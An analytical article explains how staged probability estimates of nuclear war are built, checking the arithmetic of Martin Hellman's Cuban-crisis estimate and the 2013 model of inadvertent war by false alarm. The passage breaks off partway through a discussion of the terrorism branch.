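# Estimating nuclear war and engineered pandemics in stages: how published uncertainty ranges were made and what they imply for AI risk

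## What a staged estimate is and what its range can mean

A staged estimate is a probability of catastrophe that an analyst reaches by splitting the path to the catastrophe into stages, giving each stage a probability, and multiplying. Each stage is an event or condition that must follow the earlier ones for the catastrophe to happen. The method comes from engineering, where it is part of probabilistic risk assessment. Safety analysts use it for nuclear reactors and spacecraft, whose worst failures are too rare to count. Researchers have since applied it to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. There has never been a full-scale nuclear war from which to calculate a yearly rate, but an analyst can still estimate how often the early stages occur and how likely each later stage is once they have.

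Published estimates of this kind usually come with a range, such as "between 0.1 and 6 percent". Very different methods can produce similar-looking ranges, so readers can't tell how much to trust a range without knowing how it was made.

### The product rule

For three stages A, B and C, the rule is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Every term after the first is a conditional probability, the probability of a stage given that all earlier stages have occurred. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) recommends computing a scenario's probability as a series of such terms, because the conditioning captures how events depend on one another.

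The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes an accident sequence in which a plant loses power from the grid, its emergency diesel generators fail, and its electric cooling pumps stop. In an invented record of 1,000 years of plant operation, storms cut grid power in 100 of the years. The generators fail in 20 of the years, including 10 of the 100 storm years, because storms also flood generator rooms. The pumps stop in 20 of the years, including all 10 in which both the grid and the generators failed.

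| Stage | Share of all years | Share of years in which the earlier stages occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Grid power lost | 10% | 10% |
| Generators fail | 2% | 10% (10 of 100) |
| Pumps stop | 2% | 100% (10 of 10) |
| Product | 0.004% | 1% |

The full sequence happened in 10 years out of 1,000, so the correct figure is 1 percent. Multiplying the three overall shares gives a figure 250 times too low, even though each share is correct, because this method is valid only if the stages are independent. The result can also be too high. A frightening crisis may make leaders more careful, which makes the next stage less likely than usual.

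### Rates, annual probabilities and lifetimes

A chain usually begins with something that can happen more than once, such as a false alarm or a military crisis, so the analyst starts from an initiating event rate, the average number of times per year that the first event occurs. Course material from Idaho National Laboratory defines a rate as the number of occurrences of an event in a defined interval, so a rate, unlike a probability, can exceed one. If a radar network produces 20 false alarms a year and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to war, the product is 0.002 wars per year. At values that small, the rate is nearly equal to the probability of at least one war in the year. The difference grows at higher rates. If events occur independently at a steady rate of 0.5 per year, the chance of at least one in a given year is about 39 percent.

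Time has to come into the answer as well. The Stanford engineer Martin Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, refuses to speak of "the probability of a nuclear war" at all, because the phrase has no meaning until someone names a period. To convert an annual probability p into a probability over n years, take the chance of getting through every year and subtract it from one:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the risk of nuclear war is 1 percent a year, a child with a life expectancy of 85 years has a 57 percent chance of being alive when one happens. Multiplying the annual risk by the number of years would give 85 percent, because multiplication is a good approximation only when the total is small. Over 100 years it would give 100 percent. *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a handout for Hellman's course at Stanford University, gives the correct figure as about 63 percent.

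Converting annual risk to lifetime risk also narrows the range. Hellman puts the annual risk of nuclear war at roughly 1 percent, meaning anything from a third of a percent to 3 percent, the range that rounds to 1 percent at the nearest power of ten. Over 85 years, that range becomes 25 to 92 percent. The top of the range goes from nine times the bottom to less than four times, only because a probability cannot exceed 100 percent. For the same reason, the order of averaging and converting matters. Someone who gives equal credence to the two annual figures should put the lifetime risk at about 59 percent, the average of 25 and 92. Averaging the annual figures first and then converting gives 76 percent.

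All of this assumes a constant annual risk, though the risk clearly varies from year to year. Hellman thinks the worst month of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than a tenth of all the nuclear risk in 66 years of deterrence. He still uses a constant rate, reasoning that nobody knows when the next such month will come.

### Event trees, fault trees and the Concorde

An event tree is a diagram that starts from an initiating event and branches at each later question, usually into success and failure. The NRC illustrates it with a parachute jump. The main chute opens or it doesn't; if it doesn't, the reserve opens or it doesn't. That gives three endings, two of them safe. A staged estimate is the arithmetic along a single path through such a tree. Where several paths end in the catastrophe, an analyst has to add them up, so one chain gives at most part of the total. (Hellman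 uses "event tree" for the whole collection of chains that can end in the catastrophe.)

A fault tree runs in the opposite direction, from a failure back to its causes, through AND and OR connections. The reserve chute fails if it tangles or never deploys, so an OR joins those two causes. If the jumper has both a rip cord and an automatic release, the chute never deploys only when both fail, so an AND joins those failures. If the rip cord fails once in 100 jumps and the release fails in one of every 50 of those cases, the chute never deploys once in 5,000 jumps. Adding a tangle once in 1,000 jumps brings the reserve's failure rate to about 1.2 in 1,000. A University of Idaho textbook recommends using fault trees to supply a branch probability that the analyst cannot get directly.

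Hellman uses the Air France Concorde that crashed outside Paris in July 2000 as an example. The accident had four steps: a tyre blew out after striking debris on the runway, the exploding tyre ruptured a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the fire brought the aircraft down. No Concorde had killed anyone before that day. But Hellman points out that Concorde tyres had been failing at 10 to 100 times the rate of tyres on ordinary airliners, and that more than a tenth of those failures had pierced a fuel tank. The first two steps had therefore already happened together repeatedly, and analysts could have approximated the probabilities of the other two from fires and crashes on subsonic and military aircraft. He concludes that a proper risk assessment might well have led to the Concorde being grounded before the crash.

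He argues that partial failures are evidence about a disaster that has not yet happened. He compares each year without nuclear war to a coin toss that lands tails. We learn little about how the coin is weighted from a run of 66 tails, but we learn a good deal more if we know whether some of those tosses teetered on edge first.

The official investigation supports him on the early steps. *Concorde Accident Report* (2022), by the French air accident bureau BEA, counts 57 earlier tyre bursts or deflations, of which six led to a pierced tank and none to a fire. Six punctures without a fire are weak reassurance, because even if each had carried a 39 percent chance of fire, a run of six without one would occur one time in twenty.

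The report supports his argument much less on the later steps. After the worst of those incidents, at Washington in 1979, the manufacturer Aerospatiale studied what a tyre burst could cause, including fire. It found the overall danger greater than the certifiers had assumed, but judged the risk of fire limited, partly because the holes were small and the leak slow. The airlines fitted stronger tyres and wheels, and further trials persuaded the engineers that the underside of the wing needed no shield. In 2000 a large piece of tyre struck a tank, and a large section of the tank's skin tore outwards from the inside, through a mechanism nobody had seen on a civil aircraft. The BEA concluded that the accident "was not predictable, even through deep analysis of all the in-service events".

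That verdict seems too strong for the chain as a whole, given how often tyres burst, but it does expose a weakness in using near misses. The tank was pierced in 6 of the 57 recorded cases, and all six were small punctures. They count if stage two is "something pierces the tank", but if it is "the tank ruptures", the record contains no cases and the punctures are evidence about a different event. Near misses can help estimate the early stages of a chain fairly well. Estimates of the later stages rely on analogy, and Aerospatiale's analogy from small leaks to large ones was wrong.

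### Dependence and correlated uncertainty

Dependence between events is one of two kinds of linkage between stages that are easy to confuse. It means that whether one stage occurs changes the probability of another. For example, a bus is more likely to be full when the train is cancelled. Engineers encounter dependence when a single cause can disable both a system and its backup. NASA's *Multi Purpose Habitat PRA Training* gives the example of two valves of the same design, on redundant lines in the same environment, which are more likely to fail together than if their failures were independent.

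Correlated uncertainty means that if one stage's probability is higher than we thought, another's probably is too. For example, a homeowner might guess how long an unfamiliar builder will need for the kitchen and for the bathroom. If the kitchen runs late, the homeowner should expect the bathroom to run late too, even though one job doesn't delay the other, because both guesses relied on the same belief about the builder.

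Making each stage's probability conditional on the earlier stages accounts for dependence between events, as it did with the generators and pumps. Uncertainty about those probabilities can still be correlated across stages, because it comes from the limits of the analyst's knowledge. The American offshore drilling regulator, BSEE (2017), uses a die and a coin to distinguish this kind of uncertainty from chance. The roll of a fair die is uncertain only because of chance, while how often a particular coin lands heads is uncertain because we haven't tossed it enough to know. A range around a stage's probability normally expresses lack of knowledge, as in the coin example.

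### Four things a printed range can be

The simplest way to combine the ranges for several stages is endpoint multiplication, which means multiplying all the low values to get the lower bound and all the high values to get the upper. Three stages with ranges of 10 to 40 percent each give a combined range of 0.1 to 6.4 percent. If 10 and 40 percent are true limits for every stage, the answer must lie in that combined range, but the calculation doesn't show which part of it is more likely. Hellman, who used intervals in 2008, later preferred probability distributions for this reason. A distribution can be informative even if it covers every value from 0 to 1, whereas an interval that wide gives no information about a probability.

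The range may instead be a percentile interval from sampling. A computer draws a value for each stage from a distribution, multiplies the draws, and repeats this many thousands of times. The reported range is usually the 90 percent interval, which runs from the 5th percentile of the products to the 95th. Suppose each of three stages has a 5th percentile of 10 percent and a 95th of 40 percent, on a lognormal curve (a bell curve on a scale where equal steps are equal ratios). If the draws are independent, the 90 percent interval for the product is about 0.24 to 2.7 percent. This is much narrower than the endpoint range of 0.1 to 6.4 percent from the same inputs, because three independent draws all fall below their 5th percentiles only once in 8,000 tries on average. If the three draws rise and fall together completely, the 90 percent interval is the same as the endpoint range.

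Some ranges report a spread of opinion among experts. Participants in the Cuban missile crisis later put the odds of war anywhere from about 1 percent (the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy) to as much as 50 percent (President Kennedy). Such a range depends on who answered, and one more outlier can widen it. It has no stated probability of containing the true value, and experts who share a blind spot will give similar wrong answers. Formal expert elicitation still produces opinions, but it makes them easier to examine. The NRC distinguishes it from ordinary expert judgment by its structured procedure and documentation.

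Finally, "from X to Y" can give separate figures for two scenarios. An engineer may write that a town's yearly flood risk is from 0.5 to 4 percent, meaning 0.5 percent with the dam standing and 4 percent without it. The range then doesn't show the uncertainty in either figure, and its midpoint describes neither scenario. To combine the figures into one estimate, a reader needs to know how likely the dam is to fail.

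### Questions to put to any staged estimate

The National Academies ask analysts to state their uncertainties, dependencies and time horizon clearly enough for outsiders to check them. If an analyst has not done so, the reader can try to reconstruct them.

- Which stages carry a range? A fixed value, meaning a stage probability entered as a single number, adds no width to the result. In the three-stage example, fixing two stages at 20 percent gives a final range of 0.4 to 1.6 percent, narrower than either version above, though nobody has learned anything new.
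- Where did each range come from? A count of past events, a survey, an analogy and the author's own guess can all produce "10 to 40 percent".
- How did the author combine the ranges? The same inputs gave an upper end of 6.4 percent by one method and 2.7 percent by another.
- What did the author assume about dependence? Check that each probability is conditional on the earlier stages, and then whether the uncertainties could all be too low, or too high, for a shared reason.
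- What did the author leave out? Other routes to the same catastrophe are the obvious candidates, along with years unlike the ones that supplied the data.

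## Multiplying low ends and high ends in Hellman's nuclear war estimate

In March 2008 Martin Hellman, a co-inventor of public key cryptography, published a staged estimate of the risk of nuclear war in an engineering honour society's magazine. He had searched the literature and consulted experts on risk analysis and national security but found no earlier study that estimated how often deterrence fails. In a short summary of the work, he puts the risk of full-scale nuclear war at 0.02 to 0.5 percent a year.

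Hellman was working alone, so he simplified the problem by considering only one route to war, a crisis over Cuba. He later explained the four stages in plain language in the handout for his course at Stanford University.

| Stage | Hellman's value | Where it came from | Running product, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event occurs that could start a crisis over Cuba | 6% a year | Three events in 50 years | 6% |
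| The event becomes a major crisis | One third | One of those three events | 2% |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | 10 to 50% | Participants' recollections of 1962 | 0.2 to 1% |
| Full-scale nuclear war follows | 10 to 50% | Hellman's judgment | 0.02 to 0.5% |

Hellman gave ranges for only two of the four stages. He multiplied the low ends to get the bottom of the result (2 percent × 10 percent × 10 percent) and the high ends to get the top (2 percent × 50 percent × 50 percent). The top is 25 times the bottom because the high end of each range is five times the low end. He used single values for the first two stages, although he was not certain of either.

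The bottom of the range is right only if leaders in a crisis are unlikely to use a nuclear weapon and also unlikely to escalate after using one. The top is right only if both are as likely as Hellman thinks plausible. Sampling a probability for each of these two stages would give a narrower range unless the errors in the two estimates are positively correlated.

### One crisis in 50 years

The initiating event rate comes from three episodes. The United States began placing nuclear missiles in Turkey in 1961, which helped bring on the Cuban missile crisis. In the 1980s President Reagan threatened to reimpose the naval blockade of Cuba, which the United States had lifted as part of the deal that ended that crisis. In the 2000s the United States planned a missile defence system in Eastern Europe, and in 2008 some in the Russian military talked of basing bombers in Cuba in response.

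Only the missiles in Turkey led to a major crisis, which is why Hellman used one third. He considered whether this was too high, since governments might have learned from 1962. But he reasoned that the two later episodes would not have happened if governments had learned enough, and he treated the two considerations as cancelling out.

The number of initiating events on the list does not affect the answer, because it cancels out. The list is debatable, since Reagan never reimposed the blockade and a historian might add other provocations. But with six events instead of three, the rate would double to 12 percent a year, the share that became crises would halve to one sixth, and the product would still be 2 percent. The first two stages together contribute only the observation that there was one Cuban crisis in 50 years. In his 2021 chapter, Hellman merges them into a single rate of major crises,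 because fewer parameters leave less room for error or unconscious bias.

Hellman accepts that one could also argue for 1 percent or 4 percent a year, but even that range is narrow for a rate based on one event. If crises occur independently at a steady rate, a true rate of 0.1 percent a year would still produce at least one crisis in 50 years about one time in 20, and a true rate of 9.5 percent a year would produce no more than one crisis about as often.

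### Why Hellman set Bundy's 1 percent aside

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon against an opponent who could retaliate in kind, so Hellman had no past cases from which to estimate the next stage. He instead used the recollections and judgments of people who lived through the 1962 crisis, a method he describes as a crude form of expert elicitation. President Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, feared he would not live to see another Saturday night. McGeorge Bundy estimated about 1 percent, and another of Kennedy's advisers, Douglas Dillon, recalled in 1987 that he and others had seen no real risk of a nuclear exchange.

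Hellman writes that these statements support a range of 1 to 50 percent. He then uses 10 to 50 percent, discounting Bundy's and Dillon's statements because of two facts that neither man considered.

Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. American destroyers, unaware of this, dropped small depth charges to make the submarines surface. According to a crew member, the captain of one submarine believed that war might already have started and ordered his nuclear torpedo armed before others dissuaded him. Americans learned of this only in 2002. The Soviets also had battlefield nuclear weapons on Cuba for use against an invasion. Kennedy's generals and several senators were pressing him to invade, and the records of the White House meetings show little concern about such weapons.

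This is a good reason to think that Bundy's figure was too low, but it does not produce the figure of 10 percent, and Hellman gives no derivation for that number. It also applies to Kennedy, who knew no more about the torpedoes than Bundy did. Correcting every participant's estimate for the missing facts would raise Kennedy's odds too, but Hellman discarded the low figures and left the top of the range alone. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) also warns that participants sometimes had motives to play the danger down and sometimes to exaggerate it.

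The 2021 chapter contains a rough check on the 10 percent. Hellman puts the chance that the submarine would have fired its torpedo at around 25 percent, assuming that two officers had to agree and that each independently had a 50 percent chance of wanting to fire. Two men in the same overheated submarine, hearing the same explosions, are unlikely to have decided independently. If they always reached the same view, the chance would be 50 percent. Neither number is very reliable, but if the crew member's account is roughly right, it is hard to justify an estimate as low as 1 percent for the risk of the whole crisis.

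Hellman's own accounts of this range conflict. In the chapter, he recalls that his 2008 paper used 1 to 50 percent, but the course handout and Blackman (2009), in *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think*, both list 10 to 50 percent. The chapter's 1 percent is probably a slip, because it would have given a low end of 0.002 percent a year instead of the published 0.02 percent.

The participants' odds were for October 1962, but Hellman applies them to any future crisis of that size. His 10 to 50 percent range covers only disagreement about 1962, not uncertainty about how the odds have changed since. He does discuss what has changed. Modern weapons have better safeguards against unauthorised use, but commanders would press to remove them in a crisis. Kennedy had almost a week to think before the public knew, and his adviser George Ball later said that a decision in the first 48 hours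 would almost certainly have been wrong. A president today might not get that week. Hellman suspects that the odds have changed little overall, which may be so.

### Is the last stage really conditional?

In a footnote, Hellman says that multiplying probabilities is sometimes wrong but is legitimate here because his are conditional. He is right as far as the definitions go, since the last stage is defined as the probability of full-scale war once someone has used a nuclear weapon, which is the correct quantity to multiply by. But it is unclear whether his range of 10 to 50 percent is an estimate of that probability.

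Hellman gives no separate evidence for this stage's range of 10 to 50 percent. He points out that Kennedy told the families of White House staff to leave Washington or stay near a telephone, which suggests that Kennedy was thinking of full-scale nuclear war when he gave his odds. McNamara's fear of not surviving the week suggests the same. Hellman concedes that, if so, the 0.2 to 1 percent a year from the previous stage is already the risk of full-scale war. He multiplied it by 10 to 50 percent anyway, "to avoid being seen as alarmist".

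So the same recollections can't support both stages, whichever way we read Kennedy's odds. If he meant full-scale war, the extra multiplication makes the result two to ten times too low. If he meant any use of a nuclear weapon, his odds don't cover what would have happened next. Hellman says that his range for the last stage depended mostly on how people behave in crises, but his evidence came from a crisis in which no nuclear weapon went off. Leaders who held back in October 1962 might have behaved differently after losing a destroyer to a nuclear torpedo. The shock might have stopped them, or they might have felt obliged to retaliate.

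Hellman cites some evidence about that later moment, and much of it suggests escalation. McNamara said afterwards that Soviet nuclear fire on an American invasion force would have required a nuclear response. Hellman's submission to the National Academies, *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (2020), describes a 1983 American war game called Proud Prophet. The American strategy assumed that Soviet leaders would accept a ceasefire once they saw that the West was willing to use nuclear weapons. In the game, the Soviet side instead answered with an enormous salvo, the United States retaliated, and half a billion people died in the initial exchanges. Hellman also lists games that ended badly in 2004 and 2018, but he doesn't report how many ended well, so his list can't show how often games end badly.

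By 2022 Hellman had stopped separating the last two stages and put the chance that a crisis like 1962 would become a full-scale nuclear war at more than 10 percent. Multiplying those two stages in his 2008 estimate gives a range of 1 to 25 percent. He argues that humanity would not have much chance of surviving ten such crises. The chance of surviving all ten is 35 percent if each carries a 10 percent risk of war, and 90 percent if each carries a 1 percent risk. If such a crisis happens every 50 years, the 2022 figure implies a risk above 0.2 percent a year, ten times the bottom of the range he published in 2008.

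### Putting the omitted values back

Hellman's multiplication leaves out two alternative estimates that he mentions, a crisis rate of 1 to 4 percent a year and Bundy's figure of 1 percent. Including them would require no new research.

| Crises per year | Nuclear weapon used | Full-scale war follows | Result, per year | Top divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 to 50% | 10 to 50% | 0.02 to 0.5% | 25 |
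| 1 to 4% | 10 to 50% | 10 to 50% | 0.01 to 1% | 100 |
| 2% | 1 to 50% | 10 to 50% | 0.002 to 0.5% | 250 |
| 1 to 4% | 1 to 50% | 10 to 50% | 0.001 to 1% | 1,000 |

Over a 78-year life, the published range comes to a risk of between 1.5 percent and one in three, and the widest version to between 0.08 and 54 percent.

The wide range isn't a better estimate than the published one. Its low end assumes that crises are rare, that Bundy was right despite what he didn't know, and that escalation is also unlikely. Bundy's figure deserves less weight than the others, but multiplying endpoints doesn't allow for that, because the analyst must either leave a value out or let it set an end of the range. That choice accounts for much of the difference between a factor of 25 and a factor of 1,000.

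J. Wesley Hines, who taught nuclear engineering at the University of Tennessee, noticed the same weak point early on, when the magazine IEEE Spectrum showed him the appendix with the calculation. In the passage that Slashdot quoted, he judged the methods justified but said that some could argue with the numbers, which had large uncertainties because the events were so rare.

Hellman defends his estimate by arguing that a disagreement about inputs matters only if it changes his conclusion, which was that the risk is far above what society accepts elsewhere. He compares it with the risk from a modern nuclear power plant, whose chance of catastrophic failure he puts at less than one in a million a year. The published range equals the risk from 200 to 5,000 such plants, and the widened range equals the risk from 10 to 10,000. Even the low end of the widened range is ten times too high by that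 standard, and a nuclear war would be far worse than a reactor accident.

That defence is adequate for the question Hellman was asking, but not for deciding how to divide a budget between preventing nuclear war and preventing pandemics, because a thousandfold uncertainty could reverse the decision.

### What "lower bound" covers

Hellman calls his result a lower bound because it counts only one route to nuclear war, a crisis over Cuba. He names a crisis over Georgia and a nuclear terrorist attack as other possible triggers, and including them could only increase the total.

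The label fits only the 0.02 percent figure. If the annual risk from Cuban-type crises lies between 0.02 and 0.5 percent, then the annual risk from all causes is at least 0.02 percent. It could be below 0.5 percent or much higher, because 0.5 percent is an upper limit only for Cuban-type crises. Quoting "0.02 to 0.5 percent" as a range for nuclear war in general wrongly treats the upper limit for one cause as the upper limit for all causes.

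Even the floor depends on the inputs. Leaving out other routes makes the estimate too low, but overestimating a stage makes it too high, and the omission may not outweigh the overestimate. With crises at 1 percent a year and Bundy's figure restored, the floor drops to 0.001 percent.

### A simpler route to 1 percent a year

Hellman now uses a cruder, order-of-magnitude argument to estimate the overall risk. He credits James Scouras of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory with persuading him that this was more appropriate for now, and that a full staged analysis would need great care to keep bias out. He used to choose low numbers deliberately so that he wouldn't look alarmist, but he has stopped doing so.

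In the new argument, Hellman arrives at a risk of 1 percent a year by ruling out the powers of ten on either side. A risk of 10 percent a year is too high, because the chance of getting through 66 years of deterrence without a nuclear war would then be about one in a thousand. A risk of 0.1 percent a year is too low, because present policies could then continue for about 1,000 years before war became likely. One major crisis in 66 years implies about 15 in 1,000 years, and Hellman thinks at least one of those would probably end in nuclear war.

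*An existential discussion* (Hellman and Cerf, 2021) presents an earlier version of the estimate as one side of a debate, with about ten crises on the scale of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis and 100 lesser ones per 1,000 years. By then Hellman had informally asked roughly 1,000 people about the two limits, and the vast majority agreed with both. William Perry, a former defence secretary with a doctorate in mathematics, also accepts the 1 percent figure.

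The accompanying range, from a third of a percent to 3 percent, is narrower than Hellman's argument supports. Rejecting 0.1 percent and 10 percent still leaves a range spanning a factor of 100. His spans only a factor of nine because he rounds to the nearest power of ten, and he offers no evidence against, say, 0.2 percent. He also concedes in a note that the 66 years alone cannot exclude 10 percent, and that a former senior defence official told him he would not rule out that figure.

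Hellman's new method still depends on how likely a crisis is to become a war. One major crisis in 66 years is a rate of about 1.5 percent a year. If only major crises could lead to nuclear war, a risk of 1 percent a year would require two in three of them to do so, which is more than Kennedy's highest figure. With Kennedy's odds of one in three to even, the risk is about 0.5 to 0.8 percent a year, which rounds to 1 percent. With a 10 percent chance per crisis, the minimum Hellman proposed in 2022, it is 0.15 percent a year, which rounds to 0.1 percent, the value he rejects. His estimate therefore needs either Kennedy's odds, read as odds of full-scale war, or a large contribution from lesser crises. He lists many of these, from the Taiwan Strait in the 1990s to Georgia in 2008, but does not estimate their share of the risk.

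The 1 percent estimate is also for an ordinary year. Hellman compares it to playing Russian roulette with the whole world about once every 15 years. In October 2022 he estimated that the war in Ukraine had raised this to about once a year for as long as the war lasted. Playing once a year means a one in six chance, or about 17 percent a year, well above the 10 percent he had ruled out for normal times.

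## Sampling every stage from a distribution in the 2013 model of war by false alarm

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, gave nearly every stage of their model a probability distribution and had a computer draw a value from each one 10,000 times. Hellman had given two of his four stages no range, and for the other two he could use only the ends of the range. Unlike Hellman, they considered only inadvertent war, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for a real attack and launches what its leaders believe is a counterattack. They excluded deliberate attacks and unauthorised launches. They estimated the risk of such a war at 0.02 to 7 percent a year, with a median of 0.9 percent.

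### From a sensor reading to a launch

Both countries watch for missiles with satellites, which detect the hot exhaust of a launch, and with radar, which detects missiles in flight. When one kind of sensor detects a possible attack, the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) calls a Missile Display Conference, and operators investigate. Most alarms end at this stage. If the other kind of sensor confirms the report, NORAD calls a Threat Assessment Conference. If NORAD is then highly confident that the attack is real, it calls a Missile Attack Conference, where the president must decide whether to launch before the incoming warheads could disrupt a coordinated response.

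Little public information exists about the Russian procedure, so the authors assume it has the same three levels. They know of no attack conference in the United States and count one rough equivalent in Russia. In 1995, a Norwegian research rocket looked on radar like a missile from an American submarine, and the alarm reached Russia's leaders, who did not launch.

The 2013 model arranges these steps in a fault tree with inadvertent war at the top. Either a launch in a calm period or a launch in a crisis is enough to cause it. A launch in a calm period requires three things: an alarm at the level of a threat conference, its escalation to an attack conference, and a decision to launch.

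The crisis branch needs the same three things, but more kinds of alarm can start it. In a crisis, a display-level alarm counts as a threat-level one if operators can't identify it as false before the leaders' time runs out. This assumption relies on the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, who wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence, and that any two of them justified high confidence. In a crisis, intelligence already suggests an attack, so a single faulty sensor could be enough to justify high confidence.

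Some analysts think leaders would never believe an alarm in a calm period, so the model was run in two versions. The main version, "Danger Calm", allows a launch in either branch, and "Safe Calm" removes the calm branch.

### Multiplying along branches and adding across them

One formula covers the whole tree:

x = Σᵢ xᵢ Πⱼ pᵢⱼ

Here xᵢ is the number of alarms of type i per year, and the pᵢⱼ are the probabilities of the conditions that must hold for such an alarm to end in war. The analyst multiplies these values along each branch and adds the results. The total, x, is the rate of launches per year, and the probability of at least one launch in the year is 1 − e⁻ˣ.

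For example, suppose the United States holds two threat conferences a year in calm periods, 1.3 percent of them become attack conferences, and the president launches in a third of those. The launch rate is then 2 × 0.013 × 0.33, or about 0.009 a year. The full calculation has similar terms for Russia, crises, and a nuclear terrorist attack that looks like an attack by the other country.

### The main inputs

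Several of the technical inputs come from an older model in *Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986). Wallace and colleagues studied what would happen in a crisis if both sides adopted launch on warning, meaning that each side was ready to launch on evidence from one kind of sensor. They concluded that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of lengthy crises. They did not estimate how often crises happen, so Barrett and colleagues had to add that estimate.

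| Input | Values | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a crisis in a year | Triangular: 0, 2%, 6% | Hellman's one crisis and three possible triggers in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | Uniform: 13 to 30 days | The Cuban missile crisis |
| Display conferences per year | 43, 70, 78, 149, 186, 218 or 255 | NORAD's counts for 1977 to 1983 |
| Threat conferences per year | 0 (chance 4/7) or 2 (chance 3/7) | The same seven years |
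| Average time to resolve a display alarm | Triangular: 1, 3.5, 6 minutes | Wallace and colleagues, and later work by Sennott |
| Russia's decision time in a crisis, land-based missile | Triangular: 9, 16, 23 minutes | Wallace and colleagues |
| Russia's decision time in a crisis, submarine missile | Triangular: 0, 0, 1 minute | Wallace and colleagues |
| Share of alarms that look like land-based missiles | Uniform: 0 to 100% | No data |

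A uniform distribution makes every value in the range equally likely. A triangular distribution rises in a straight line from the lowest value to the most likely one, then falls in a straight line to the highest. The crisis distribution is lopsided, so its average is about 2.7 percent, higher than Hellman's 2 percent. It starts at zero to allow for the possibility that such crises can no longer happen. The 13 days run from when American leaders learned of the missiles in Cuba to the settlement. American forces stayed on heightened alert for 30 days.

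The alarm counts come only from the United States, and NORAD stopped releasing them in the mid-1980s, but the model applies them to both countries and to the present day. The model also treats the seven years as interchangeable, which hides changes over time. The number of display conferences rose every year, while all six threat conferences occurred between 1978 and 1980, with none in the next three years. The early figures for threat conferences may reflect a procedure that NORAD later tightened.

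Decision times matter because operators may need several minutes to recognise a false alarm. In the model, the chance that an alarm is still unresolved after w minutes is e^(−w/y), where y is the average time to resolve one. If y is 3.5 minutes and Russian leaders have 16 minutes to decide, 1 percent of alarms are still unresolved at the deadline. For a missile fired from a submarine near the Russian coast, the average decision time in the model is about 20 seconds, and 91 percent of alarms are still unresolved when it ends.

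At average alarm rates, the two countries together would have about 17 display alarms in a typical three-week crisis. If half of them looked like submarine missiles, five or six would be unresolved when the time ran out.

### Estimating a probability from failures that never happened

No leader has ever launched nuclear weapons because of a false alarm, but leaders have faced that decision perhaps once, so zero can't be the right estimate of the probability. Dividing the number of launches by the number of chances still gives zero. Quigley and Revie (2011) point out in *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events* that traditional statistical procedures give this result whenever an event has not occurred, however few chances it has had.

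Barrett and colleagues use a formula from Bailey (1997), in *Estimation from Zero‐Failure Data*. Bailey had found it in use in only one corner of risk analysis, the testing of explosives. For a failure that has not occurred in n chances, the probability density for its unknown probability p is:

f(p) = (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ

Before seeing any evidence, the analyst treats every value of p, the probability of the failure, from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The analyst then weights each value by how probable the observed record would be if that value were correct. The chance of avoiding the failure n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so high values of p lose weight. The factor n + 1 only makes the total probability equal one.

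For a launch in a calm period, the 2013 model uses n = 1 because of the Norwegian rocket, and the density becomes 2(1 − p). The density is 1.8 at a launch probability of 10 percent and 0.2 at 90 percent, so the lower probability is nine times as plausible. The average is one third, but there is still a one in four chance that p is above 50 percent.

For a launch in a crisis, the 2013 paper found no relevant case. With n = 0, the density is flat and its average is one half.

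| Chances without a failure | Average estimate | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5 to 95% |
| 1 | 33% | 2.5 to 78% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 0.5 to 24% |
| 74 | 1.3% | 0.07 to 3.9% |

The average is always 1/(n + 2). With 74 chances, the record mostly determines this average, but with one chance or none, the starting assumption does. The model puts the average probability that a president would launch in a crisis at one half only because the formula returns that value when there is no evidence.

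With so little data, the uniform starting distribution has a large effect on the answer, although *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* describes it as a common choice for analysts who want their starting point to have no material effect. The same article mentions a family of starting distributions that can favour low probabilities. If an analyst picked one with an average of 1 in 11, the Norwegian case would lower that average to 1 in 12, compared with one third under the uniform distribution, and the calm branch would shrink to a quarter of its size.

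The authors concede that the weakness of their approach may be most obvious at the launch stage. They also say that such methods are better for giving a range than a best estimate, which seems right.

They use the same formula for the promotion of a threat conference to an attack conference, with n equal to the estimated number of threat conferences so far. The formula doesn't fit their own history well, because they treat the Norwegian rocket alarm as having reached the highest level. Unless only American alarms count, promotion has therefore happened once. With one promotion in n chances, the average estimate would be 2/(n + 2), twice what their formula gives.

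### What 10,000 samples produced

The authors used Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the 10,000 draws evenly over each distribution.

| Annual probability of inadvertent war | Launch possible in calm and crisis | Launch possible only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| 90 percent interval | 0.02 to 7% | 0.001 to 5% |
| Top of the interval divided by bottom | 350 | 5,000 |

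Sampling normally gives a narrower range than multiplying endpoints, but the 2013 model's range is wider than Hellman's, whose upper end is only 25 times its lower end. This is because Hellman's two input ranges each run from 10 to 50 percent, while several of the distributions here run from 0 to 1. Multiplying the endpoints of such inputs would be useless, since the result would run from zero to near certainty.

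The mean is at least twice the median in both versions because the results are skewed. If ten runs gave nine results of 0.5 percent and one of 15.5 percent, the median would be 0.5 percent but the mean would be 2 percent, since one high result can raise the average more than a low one can lower it.

Multiplying uncertain probabilities tends to produce this shape. The authors' treatment of terrorism shows it well. After estimating how often terrorists might explode a nuclear weapon somewhere in the world, they multiply by three probabilities about which they had almost no information:

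- that the attack would be in the United States or Russia
- that it would resemble an attack by the other country
- that the alarm would become an attack conference

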